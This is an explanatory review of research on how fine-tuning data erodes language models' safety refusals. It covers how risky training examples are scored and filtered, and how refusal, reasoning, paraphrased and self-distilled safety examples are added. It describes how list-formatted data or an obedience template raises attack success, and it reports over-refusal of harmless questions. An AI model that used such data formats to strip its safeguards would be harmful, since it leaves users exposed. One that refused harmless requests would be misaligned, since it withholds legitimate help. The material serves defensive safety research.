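The other version looks for benign examples whose gradients overlap with those of harmful ones. The researchers took 10 requests about illegal activities and paired each with both a harmful answer and a safe one. The score of a benign example z is

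score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

where g(z) is the example's gradient over the first 10 tokens of its answer, and g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients for the harmful and safe answers. They rescaled the gradients first, because otherwise the method favoured short answers.

The scores separated riskier examples from safer ones only when they included the comparison with safe answers. Without it, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples produced an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the 100 highest-scoring ones. With it, the lowest-scoring examples produced a rate of 3.8% and the highest-scoring 66.5%. Random examples produced 13.0%, and 100 openly harmful examples produced 65.8%. Before fine-tuning, the model had complied with none of the test requests.

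The low end of the ranking was less reliable on Dolly, where a low score did not guarantee that an example was safe. The 100 lowest-scoring examples gave a rate of 17.5%, about twice the 8.2% for random examples, although results varied a lot between runs.

Many of the riskiest Alpaca examples were lists or maths questions. Fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen list examples gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and 100 maths examples gave 56.3%. Rewriting the answers in random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. This rewriting test is more convincing because it changed the format and kept the content. The researchers suggest that such data may shift the opening of a reply from an apology to the first step of a list, which would fit the evidence that refusals depend heavily on their first few words. They did not test whether rewriting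 lists as ordinary paragraphs would make them safe.

### A direction for compliance

*DataShield* scores examples by how far they push a model towards complying. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the model's activations (its internal numbers) while it processed each answer. Subtracting the average for refusals from the average for harmful answers gives a direction, v, that represents compliance. The score of a training example is then

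score = (h_target − h_own) · v

where h_target is the average activation for the answer in the dataset and h_own is the average for the answer the model would have written itself. Generating an answer to every request would be slow, so they replaced h_own with the activation at the last token of the request.

They calculated the score at the single layer where activations for refusals and harmful answers were most clearly separated. This was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5 7B. In its exact form, the score is zero for an answer the model wrote itself, which fits Fraser and colleagues' results.

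A similar method, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), chooses the layer by experiment. It rescales the weights of individual layers and measures how the number of refusals changes on 110 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill time". It then compares each training example with safe and unsafe reference examples at the most sensitive layer.

*DataShield* separated the most and least risky examples very well. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from Dolly raised the attack success rate to 91%, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones lowered it to 2%, well below its starting point. But the high-scoring examples were more often brainstorming and open questions with long answers, while the low-scoring ones were mostly classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text. A model trained on these low-scoring examples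 might reply to a harmful request so briefly that the judge finds nothing unsafe. Zhang and colleagues reported no task scores to show whether the model remained useful.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) raises a more basic objection to these methods. In its experiments, harmful and helpful prompts produced activations in overlapping regions, with no sign of a separate region for safety. In *DataShield*, by contrast, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable even after fine-tuning. A score can still be useful when there is overlap, since risky examples could score higher on average, but any cut-off will remove some safe examples and keep some risky ones.

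### Movement of the weights

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* examines how a model's weights change during fine-tuning. The researchers trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on human preferences for safe answers. Subtracting the original weights from each gave a danger direction and a safety direction. When they then fine-tuned the original model on Dolly or Alpaca, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

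The loss of safety lagged behind this movement. When Qwen3 8B was trained on Dolly, its score on a safety scale fell only from about 5 to 4 while its weights made most of their movement along the danger direction, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. A developer who tested the model early in training could therefore wrongly conclude that the data was safe.

To score an example, the researchers calculated the change in the weights from one training step on it. They measured how far this change pointed along the danger direction, subtracted how far it pointed along the safety direction, and added up the results across the model. They then split 5,000 examples into five groups of 1,000 by risk and trained a separate model on each. These are the attack success rates on a list called CategoricalHarmfulQA:

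| Model and data | Riskiest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Least risky fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 79.82% | 57.27% | 37.45% | 5.27% | 4.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 65.82% | 27.27% | 25.45% | 9.64% | 0.36% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 45.27% | 14.73% | 5.45% | 2.55% | 0.36% |

Testing all five groups is more informative than testing only the extremes. With the new method, each group did less damage than the one before it in 10 of 12 settings, which rarely happened with the older methods. A simpler method, scoring each answer with a ready-made model that rates safety, came fairly close to the new one at separating the extremes. Its average gap between the riskiest and least risky fifths was 43.76 percentage points, compared with 49.86 for the new method, but it put all five groups in the right order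 in only one of six settings.

Comparisons between methods are hard to trust because each group of researchers found that its own method worked best. In the *DataShield* tests, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* usually performed nearly as well as DataShield's own method, but it could not separate risky from safe Dolly examples for Llama 2. The rates were 1.27% for the fifth it ranked riskiest and 1.64% for the least risky.

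### Training on what is left

*DataShield* directly tests the data left after screening. Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 Alpaca or Dolly examples and trained on the rest. They repeated the test using GradSafe, an older method that pairs each request with the word "Sure" and compares the resulting gradient with those of unsafe requests. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4.

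| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 examples | 20% removed by GradSafe | 20% removed by *DataShield* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 17.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 74.25% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 58.25% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 78.75% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 59.75% | 26.75% |

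The table omits Qwen2.5 on Dolly because some of the paper's figures for it appear to be a copying mistake. The figures for training on all the data are identical to those for a different method on Llama 3 on all three safety tests.

Zhang and colleagues did not test removing a random 20% of examples, so shorter training could in principle explain some of the improvement. GradSafe is a rough substitute for this control because it removed just as many examples. It lowered the rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points, while the *DataShield* selection lowered it by 9.5 to 35 points, so most of the benefit probably came from choosing the right examples.

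Even so, only Llama 3 on Alpaca ended up close to its original safety, and it had lost little to begin with. On Dolly, the same model still complied with 60% of harmful requests. Removing the riskiest 20% of examples may leave many damaging ones behind. In the five-way split in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, training Llama 3.1 on only the second-riskiest fifth of Dolly produced a compliance rate of 57.27%, and the third fifth produced 37.45%.

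Removing more data does not always make a model safer. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) removed different shares of Tulu 3, a large public instruction dataset, before training Llama 3.2 1B on the rest. The researchers measured safety with an automated attack that searches for text to get past refusals. Without screening, the attack succeeded 38% of the time. Removing the riskiest 20% of examples, as ranked by a gradient method, lowered this to 30.33%, but removing 40% brought it back to 39%. When a language model judged the examples by their content instead, the lowest rate was 35%, at 10% removal. The researchers think that screening eventually starts to remove data that supports safety. Shorter training is unlikely to explain the gain at 20%, because removing 40% shortened training further and gave no benefit.

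Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, did include random removal. Their method, SAFT, looks for the direction along which the activations of the whole dataset vary most. If zᵢ is the activation for example i after subtracting the dataset's average, and v₁ is that direction, the score in its simplest form is

sᵢ = (zᵢ · v₁)²

The idea is that harmful examples lie further from the centre than benign ones. This makes sense for the data used, which was 3,000 questions and answers, 10% to 30% of them labelled harmful. But in a set of harmless maths problems, the main direction of variation could just as well be answer length.

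When 30% of the training data was harmful, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 40.9% of the time after ordinary training, 37.5% after random removal and 29.6% after SAFT. Asking a language model whether each example was harmful barely helped, leaving the rate at 40.5%. Random removal alone achieved about 30% of SAFT's improvement. On a second dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, it achieved more than 60%, with rates of 18.70% after ordinary training, 16.28% after random removal and 14.79% after SAFT. A study that doesn't compare its scoring method with random removal can therefore overstate the method's benefit. SAFT did not seem to make the model less useful, as the model's answers to benign questions were about as similar to the reference answers as before.

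Choi and colleagues also removed every example labelled harmful, and the model still gave harmful answers 32.0% of the time. They infer that some examples labelled benign were damaging too, and that SAFT did slightly better because it caught a few of these. SAFT did remove many examples labelled benign, since only 54% of those it flagged at its most accurate setting were labelled harmful.

### Removing words instead of whole examples

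Discarding an example also discards whatever it teaches about the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, try to avoid this by removing individual tokens. They fine-tune one reference model on harmful data and another on good task data, and score each token in an answer by

score = log P_harm(token) − log P_task(token)

where each P is the probability that the reference model gives to the token. If the harmful model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the task model gives it 0.1, the score is about 1.6. The 10% of tokens with the highest scores stay in the text so that the rest still makes sense, but they no longer count towards the training penalty.

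A simpler approach is to ignore the first five tokens of every answer, where much of the damage seems to occur. Li and colleagues found that this made the model somewhat safer but worse at its task.

The main test used 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 openly harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the examples, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. On HEx-PHI, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a win rate of 87.54% with token selection and 65.03% when the researchers removed random tokens. On the task itself, its win rates were 68.37% with token selection and 47.97% with random removal.

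Most of the safety gain disappeared when the training data contained no openly harmful pairs, only ordinary examples and some benign ones already suspected of weakening safety. The win rate on HEx-PHI was 55.75%, almost the same as the 55.57% for SEAL, a method that removes whole examples. The benefit for the task remained, at 60.57% compared with 52.38% for SEAL. This test had no random comparison, and random removal alone had reached 65.03% in the main test, so the small gain in safety can't be credited to the choice of tokens. A win rate also doesn't measure how many harmful requests the model still answers.

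The method depends heavily on its harmful reference model. When that model was trained on 1,300 harmful examples, the win rate for Llama 2 was about 69%, but with 500 examples it was 43.81%, which is worse than not screening. Li and colleagues largely fixed this by retraining the reference model on the examples with the most suspicious tokens, though this took more computing.

### Using scores from another model

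Most of these methods need access to a model's weights or activations, which customers of a hosted service don't normally have. The provider could do the scoring, and the computing time isn't prohibitive. Zhang and colleagues scored 10,000 Alpaca examples in half an hour on one graphics processor, compared with 3.5 hours for the gradient method from *What is in Your Safe Data?* and 40 hours on two processors for SEAL. A customer working alone would have to calculate scores on an open model and hope that they applied to the provider's model.

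Some evidence suggests that examples identified as risky using one model are also risky for others. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples ranked riskiest using Llama 2 7B's representations led to an attack success rate of 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Gemma 7B, the rates were closer, at 49.3% and 34.2%.

These results show only that dangerous examples carry over from one model to another. For screening, it matters more whether the low-scoring examples are safe for the new model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports mixed results on this. When Llama 3.1 8B's scores were used to sort data for Qwen3 8B, the least risky fifth produced a rate of only 1.64%. When Qwen3 8B's scores were used for Llama, the rate was 28%, compared with 0.36% to 13.82% using Llama's own scores, depending on the dataset and the danger direction. Qwen3 8B's scores worked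 well for the larger Qwen3 32B, where the rate was 28.91% for the riskiest fifth and 2% for the least risky. The safest shortcut is therefore probably to score the data with a smaller model from the same family.

All of these transfer tests used general instruction data. Specialised data may be less predictable. In *DataRx*, GSM8K as a whole was dangerous for some of the three models but not others, so it would be risky to assume that the same maths problems are dangerous for different models.

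### When a whole maths dataset looks risky

Alpaca and Dolly contain many kinds of request, so a developer can remove the riskiest kinds and still have varied data. A maths dataset is much more uniform. Any ranking has a top 20%, even if all the examples are safe or all are risky.

*What is in Your Safe Data?* includes a small test on GSM8K. On average, the gradients of GSM8K problems pointed slightly towards those of harmful examples, with a similarity of 0.01, compared with about −0.04 for random selections. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 problems at a time.

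| Training data | Attack success rate | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.4% |
| 100 random problems | 41.0% | 21.0% |
| 100 highest-scoring problems | 53.4% | 21.0% |
| 100 lowest-scoring problems | 19.4% | 19.2% |

Choosing the lowest-scoring problems halved the average attack success rate, but the rates varied so much between runs that the size of the benefit is uncertain. The model still answered about a fifth of the harmful requests, having answered none before. Random problems raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and the lowest-scoring ones by 0.8. The researchers describe the resulting accuracy figures as similar, and the difference is nine answers out of 500, which could be chance. It could also mean that the safest problems teach the model less.

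The test is also much stricter than ordinary screening. It used just over 1% of GSM8K's 8,500 problems, which is too few for a developer who wants a good maths tutor. A developer who removed only the riskiest 20% would keep mostly problems from the middle of the ranking, and the result would probably be closer to the 41% for randomly chosen problems.

The choice of method matters too. When the researchers ranked the same maths problems by representation, they got the order backwards. Fine-tuning on the problems ranked riskiest gave an attack success rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for those ranked safest. The method had worked on Alpaca, but a developer who then used it to screen maths data would have removed the safer examples.

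Li and colleagues tested token selection on a larger maths set and reported better results. GSM8K accuracy rose from 58.59% to 62.97%, and the win rate on HEx-PHI was 93.18%. But they had mixed 11,000 openly harmful pairs into 45,000 maths examples, so the method could succeed by finding those pairs. The test therefore provides little evidence about maths data that is harmless throughout.

Screening could also remove the examples a specialised product needs most. *DataShield* gave high risk scores to long, open-ended answers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for tasks that need long reasoning. A maths tutor, for example, has to learn from worked solutions, and a medical assistant has to explain its advice. If most of those examples carry some risk, the developer has to keep them and limit the damage by training more gently or adding safety examples.

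## Kinds of safety example and how they compare

Even careful screening usually misses some examples that weaken refusals, so a developer may also need to add safety examples. These range from one-line refusals to exam questions with a warning attached. Researchers have compared several kinds directly, though often on raw models with no earlier safety training for fine-tuning to weaken.

### Eight kinds of example

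Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a chat model on MedQA's medical exam questions to build an assistant for patients and staff. The made-up pairs below show what the hospital could add to the training data. The last row shows how it could change the exam questions themselves.

| Kind | Request | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | How do I forge a prescription? | I can't help with that. |
| Refusal with reasons | How do I forge a prescription? | I can't help with that. Forging a prescription is illegal, and the medicine could be dangerous for you. |
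| Safe, helpful answer to a risky request | I've run out of blood pressure tablets. How do I forge a repeat prescription? | Call your doctor or a pharmacist today and ask about an emergency supply. |
| Normal answer to a harmless request that sounds risky | How do antibiotics kill bacteria? | Some break down the cell wall, and others stop the bacteria from making proteins. |
| Safety example in the task's format | A man asks his doctor how to forge a prescription. What should she do: (A) show him, (B) decline and ask what he needs, (C) lend him her pad? | B |
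| The model's own earlier safe answer | How do I forge a prescription? | Whatever safe answer the model gave before fine-tuning |
| Example from professional rules | I'm a doctor. My patient's employer wants to know her diagnosis. May I tell him? | Not without her consent, unless the law requires it. |
| Domain example with precautions | Which drug suits a mild headache: (A) paracetamol, (B) morphine, (C) insulin? | A. Check that your other medicines don't also contain paracetamol. |

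These kinds overlap. For example, the model's own answer may be a refusal with reasons, and the hospital could turn a confidentiality rule into an exam question. A study that changes both the content of the answers and their source can't show which change caused the result. A developer can also use any of these kinds of example to target one subject where the model tends to go wrong.

### Refusals and other answers

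In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham and colleagues tested which combination of request and answer protects a model best. They used 2,483 safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had made by turning harmful prompts into instructions and having a language model write safe answers. The WildGuard classifier sorted these examples into four groups:

- Harmful requests with refusals. One request asks for steps to steal from Starbucks, and the answer declines and explains that stealing is wrong.
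- Harmful requests with safe answers. One asks for research on religions with customs that others find intolerable, and the answer discusses practices such as forced conversions and urges respect.
- Harmless requests with refusals. One asks about the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the answer just warns that robbery is a crime.
- Harmless requests with normal answers, such as a reply to a question about cooking.

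The researchers added 50 random examples from one group at a time to 20,000 Alpaca pairs and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the result. They did this with 10 random selections from each group. Adding refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers the most. The model's answers to ordinary requests were about equally helpful whichever group the researchers added.

This result doesn't show that safe, helpful answers are a poor choice in general. A discussion of religious customs teaches a model little about how to respond when someone asks for help with a crime. Better examples, like the one about the blood pressure tablets, might have been more effective.

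The refusals in this test also mostly came with reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, examined the same collection and found that 1,922 of 2,163 answers began with a refusal and then explained it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about plain refusals.

Pham and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write refusals for about 3,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, another public collection, at a cost of about $0.70. Adding these refusals lowered the attack success rate more than adding the safe pairs already in BeaverTails. However, the two sets also contained different requests, so the refusals may not explain all of the improvement.

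### Covering more kinds of harm

The same study tested whether safety examples should cover many categories of harm. A language model sorted the examples into categories, and the researchers drew equal numbers from each. They tested the resulting models on 700 harmful prompts and had a scoring model rate each answer from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

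| Safety examples added | Random choice | Balanced across categories | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Balancing the categories made a clear difference only at 150 examples. Restricting the choice to refusals helped more at 100, but by 500 examples all three methods gave nearly the same result. Choosing examples well therefore matters most when a developer has only a few.

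The paper's abstract claims a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% from 0.05% extra data, but the paper never says what the 41% is relative to. It fits the fall from 2.37 with no safety examples to 1.39, the best score with 100 examples:

(2.37 − 1.39) ÷ 2.37 ≈ 0.41

The abstract's 0.05% appears to be a mistake, because 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000. The comparison with no safety data also overstates the benefit of selection, because 100 random examples had already lowered the score to 1.84. The best score, 1.39, is 24% below that. It came from a method that picks refusals by their similarity to labelled examples of each kind of harm. With 150 examples, the same method did slightly worse, at 1.44, so the best score may be partly due to luck.

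Pham and colleagues don't say whether they used the raw or the chat version of Llama 2. It was probably the raw one, because its scores were close to those of raw Llama 3 and much higher than those of Llama 3 Instruct. If so, most of the results show how quickly a model can learn to refuse, rather than how well it retains refusals it has already learned. A smaller test on safety-trained models did point in the same direction. With 100 examples, Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.70 with balanced refusals and 0.83 with random examples, while Qwen2.5 Instruct scored 0.97 and 1.09.

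### Reasons without a refusal

Training on refusals can make a model too cautious, especially as more are added. Kim and Kim suspected that this came from the stock opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", rather than the explanation after it. To test this, they had a language model rewrite the answers from the Bianchi collection as the refusal statement alone, the reasons alone, or both. They then trained raw models on each version together with 1,024 ordinary Alpaca pairs.

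The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 512 safety examples. OKTest is a set of harmless questions like those in XSTest, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests. On the harmless questions, the judge model counted evasive answers as refusals.

| Safety answers | XSTest, answered | OKTest, answered | AdvBench, complied | MaliciousInstruct, complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
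| Refusal statement only | 32% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasons only | 75% | 68% | 2% | 4% |
| Both | 37% | 37% | 1% | 1% |

Training a model only on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal statement, nearly doubled the share of harmless questions it answered compared with training on both. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained only on reasons warned that this was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help. It also explained how to blow up a balloon, whereas a model trained on both refused to explain this.

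The loss of safety from training on reasons only was small for Llama but larger for some other models. With 512 examples, Mistral 7B complied with 12% of the MaliciousInstruct requests after training on reasons only and 2% after training on refusal statements only. For Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 11% and 0%. On four other safety tests, which include prompts worded to get past refusals, training on reasons only worked about as well as training on both parts. The Llama models complied with an average of 20% of these requests after training on reasons only, 21% after training on both, and 25% after training on refusal statements only.

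Further experiments, each with 256 safety examples, suggest that a fixed opening is a large part of the problem. When Kim and Kim moved the refusal statement from the start of the answer to the end, the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered rose from 39% to 60%. When they put "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every reasons-only answer, the share fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase is not a refusal. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one standard kind also helped, but raised the share only to 55%.

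Models also learned to link the refusal statement to particular words. In one version of the data, the researchers added the statement only for requests containing the word "shoot". After training on this version, Llama answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%, but answered questions about drugs and killing as often as before. A single sentence of reasons, about as long as a refusal statement, worked as well as a full explanation, so the length of the answers doesn't explain the benefit of giving reasons.

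The reasons should also be specific. Llama answered 80% of the XSTest questions when the training answers named the requested act, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal", and 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior". But naming the act also slightly raised compliance with harmful requests, from 2% to 5% on MaliciousInstruct. For the hospital, a specific answer would explain what is wrong with forging a prescription instead of giving a general warning about illegal acts.

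A developer who wants to keep an explicit refusal can put the reasons before it. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 15 raw models, with 2 to 70 billion weights, on 200 such safety examples and 1,800 ordinary ones. With reasons written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B answered 96% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 64% with plain refusals, and complied with no more harmful requests. Reasons that each model wrote for itself also helped, but less.

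Both studies used raw models so that earlier safety training wouldn't affect the results. But most developers start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, and they want it to keep doing so. Kim and Kim found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 85% of the XSTest questions and complied with 7% of AdvBench requests, so it already balanced helpfulness and refusal reasonably well. Neither study shows whether reasons-only examples would preserve that balance during training on medical questions. If existing refusals depend heavily on their opening words, as Qi and colleagues argue, examples without those words might preserve the refusals less well.

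### Matching the format of the task

Ordinary safety examples look nothing like exam questions. A model trained on both might learn to refuse when a request looks like the safety data and to comply when it looks like the task data. Eiras and colleagues developed a method called Paraphrase to prevent this. They show another language model a few of the customer's examples and ask it to rewrite the safety examples in the same format and style.

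They compared Paraphrase with adding the safety examples unchanged and with adding only the 100 longest. All three used examples from the Bianchi collection. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical tasks, with a safety mixing rate of 10%. They used PIQA in its ordinary format and in three formats that a malicious user might choose. One puts each question in a template with an instruction to be absolutely obedient, another rewrites the questions as instructions with full-sentence answers, and the third does both. The table gives attack success rates on the Harmful Instructions list.

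| Format of the task data | No safety examples | Unchanged safety examples | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Obedience template | 55.96% | 23.85% | 0.00% |
| Full-sentence instructions | 29.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Obedience template and full sentences | 28.27% | 12.12% | 0.00% |

Llama 2 7B Chat showed a similar pattern. In most cases, mixing in 1% Paraphrase data kept the attack success rate below 5%. With the combined format, the other two methods never brought it below 40%, even at a mixing rate of 50%. When the dataset contained equal parts of the three malicious formats, Paraphrase reduced the attack success rate on Harmful Instructions to 0%, compared with 7.50% without safety examples and 27.88% with unchanged ones. Surprisingly, unchanged safety examples made the model less safe, and the researchers don't explain why.

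These effects are large, but nearly all of them involve data that someone altered to cause harm. PIQA did almost no damage in its ordinary format, so Paraphrase had little to repair. Full sentences are the only altered format an honest developer is likely to choose, and unchanged safety examples were enough for that format in the GPT-3.5 test. The case for matching the format is therefore strongest when the developer's own data uses an unusual template.

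Paraphrase also has drawbacks. Llama models tuned with it typically refused more of the harmless XSTest questions than those tuned with the other two methods, though fewer than the original Llama, which refused 78% of the 50 questions. The provider has to rewrite the safety examples for each new customer. Eiras and colleagues also warn that an attacker could design training data that misleads the rewriting model, perhaps into producing harmful answers instead of safe ones.

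### The model's own answers

Public safety collections usually contain another model's answers, so they teach a new style along with safe behaviour. Learning the new style may be unnecessary, since Fraser and colleagues found that a model loses less safety when it trains on answers it wrote itself. Training a model to imitate another is called distillation, or self-distillation if it learns from its own answers or those of an earlier copy of itself.

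The simplest version needs no special training software. Before fine-tuning, the developer gives the model a list of risky requests, saves its answers, removes any unsafe ones and mixes the rest into the task data. Because the model already assigns these answers a high probability, they should have little effect at first. If training on the task makes them less likely, their penalty rises, and training pushes the model back towards its earlier behaviour. The quality of the examples depends on the starting model. Mistral 7B complied with most direct harmful requests before fine-tuning, so the developer would have to discard most of its answers.

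Self-distillation still requires a list of risky requests, but in generative replay the model writes the requests too. The aim is to approximate the original safety data, which companies rarely publish, and "replay" it during later training. *GR-SAP* (2026) applies this to fine-tuning by mixing safety examples the model has written with the task data.

In tests on several model families and tasks, *GR-SAP* greatly reduced the loss of safety while leaving task performance about the same. It also worked better than public safety datasets and could do about as well as the original safety data where that was available. If this holds up, a developer loses little by not having the provider's data.

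Replay can reduce a model's weaknesses as well as preserve its strengths. *GR-SAP* made Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models less harmful than they had been before fine-tuning, presumably because the replayed examples were safer than the models' usual answers.

### Examples from professional rules

General safety examples rarely cover duties such as patient confidentiality. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a written safety policy and teaches it to a model through self-distillation, which uses two copies of that model. The "teacher" copy is given both the policy and the user's request, while the "student" copy is given only the request and learns to behave as if it had also been given the policy.

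First, a strong model such as GPT-5.4 reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The researchers then keep the requests for which the policy changes the model's behaviour the most. For each request x, the teacher and the student each write an answer, and the score is

s(x) = average log P(student's answer) − average log P(teacher's answer)

Both averages are taken per token from the student's probabilities. If they are −0.4 and −1.6, the score is 1.2, so the student gives its own answer a much higher probability per token than the one the policy calls for. A score near zero means that the policy makes little difference, so the student would learn little from the request.

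During training, the student writes an answer, and the software compares the two copies' probabilities for each next token w. It adjusts the student to reduce a measure of disagreement called the reverse KL divergence:

Σ p_student(w) × log [p_student(w) ÷ p_teacher(w)]

Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "Sure" and "Sorry", while the teacher assigns 0.1 to "Sure" and 0.9 to "Sorry". The disagreement is 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.51, and it falls to zero if the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The largest penalties fall on tokens with a high probability under the student and a low one under the teacher, such as the start of a forbidden answer.

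Wu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in medicine, law and finance. They used TRIDENT, MedSafetyBench and GuardSet-X, a collection of requests based on written safety policies. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

| Field and test | Before training | After PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, MedSafetyBench | 1.753 | 1.100 |
| Law, GuardSet-X | 3.942 | 2.083 |
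| Finance, GuardSet-X | 4.294 | 2.212 |
| Finance, TRIDENT | 1.926 | 1.132 |

They also fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, on safe answers that another model had written to follow the policy. This is closer to what a developer could do with a commercial fine-tuning service, since PolicyAlign needs both copies' probabilities for every token. In law and finance, ordinary fine-tuning left the model more harmful than PolicyAlign did, and in finance it also made the model less useful. The model answered 85.63% of harmless finance requests, down from 99.94%, and its accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of financial questions, fell from 42.00% to 35.33%. After PolicyAlign, it answered 99.32% of the harmless requests, and its accuracy was unchanged.

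On MedQA, accuracy was 58.92% before training, 57.27% after PolicyAlign and 45.95% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 45.95% may be a copying mistake, because Wu and colleagues report the same score for ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. But when the training used a general safety policy, accuracy on a set of maths problems also fell after ordinary fine-tuning, from 53.4% to 40.4%, and rose slightly to 54.2% after PolicyAlign. This supports the view that learning from its own behaviour damages a model less than imitating another model's answers.

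The tests may overstate how well both methods work. Wu and colleagues cite the three professional codes behind TRIDENT, and if their training policies drew on those codes, the model was trained on rules that also appear in the test. The researchers also taught the policies to a chat model without training it on domain data, so their results don't show whether the new behaviour would survive if a hospital fine-tuned the model on thousands of exam questions.

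### Adding precautions to the task data

A developer can add precautions to the answers in the task data rather than add separate safety examples. ElZemity and colleagues reworded cybersecurity training examples this way. The approach suits that field because defenders and attackers can use the same knowledge. For example, an answer that explains how a phishing email works might also say that staff should run practice attacks only with permission.

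A test of this method needs a control, because rewording the data changes its format as well as its message. In the headache example, the answer grows from a letter to a letter and a sentence, and the full-sentence format that Eiras and colleagues tested could weaken refusals by itself. To isolate the effect of the precautions, the control would have to add sentences of similar length that contain no safety advice.

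Answers reworded to include precautions can teach a medical assistant to mention a drug's risks, but none of them declines a request. A model trained on them could learn to give dangerous instructions and add a warning at the end. A developer who is mainly worried that fine-tuning will make the model stop refusing harmful requests would therefore probably need some refusals in the data as well.

### What researchers have compared directly

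Five of the eight kinds have been compared directly with at least one other kind of safety example: plain refusals, refusals with reasons, safe answers to risky requests, examples in the task's format and examples the model wrote itself. The kinds that did best in these comparisons have not all been tested against each other. For example, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* favours refusals over safe answers, while *Refuse without Refusal* favours reasons over refusal statements when over-refusal is also counted. These papers use different tests and starting models, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking. In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues reran several existing methods under common conditions, which gives a better basis for choosing between them.

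The evidence for examples based on professional rules is weaker. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the same policies with each other and with the original model, but they did not fine-tune a version on general safety examples. Their results show that training on material based on professional rules can make a model safer in its field than it would be with no added safety training, but not that a hospital should prefer this material to a few hundred ordinary refusals.

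None of these comparisons isolates the effect of domain examples with precautions, or of normal answers to harmless requests that sound risky. Pham and colleagues added harmless requests, but these included ordinary ones, such as how to cook something, and they mainly measured harmful answers. Questions like the one about antibiotics are instead meant to stop a model from refusing too much. To test them properly, a researcher would have to add them alongside refusals and measure how many harmless and harmful requests the model then answers.

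## How many safety examples to add, and which

A developer can sometimes prevent most of the loss of safety by adding safety examples equal to 1% of the task data. But the answers in those examples have to be safe, and many answers in public safety datasets are not. Adding too many refusals also makes a model refuse harmless requests. Researchers have proposed several ways to rank safety examples, but so far the ranking seems to matter less than excluding unsafe answers.

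### From 100 safety examples to 2,000

The often-quoted figure of 3% safety examples comes from an early experiment on base models, which had no safety training to lose. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions, a ratio of 0.5% to 10%. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture for four epochs. Most of the added answers were refusals written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

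Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmful answers became less common with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large drop. The safety examples didn't noticeably reduce the model's general ability. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 77.16% without them and 77.09% with 2,000.

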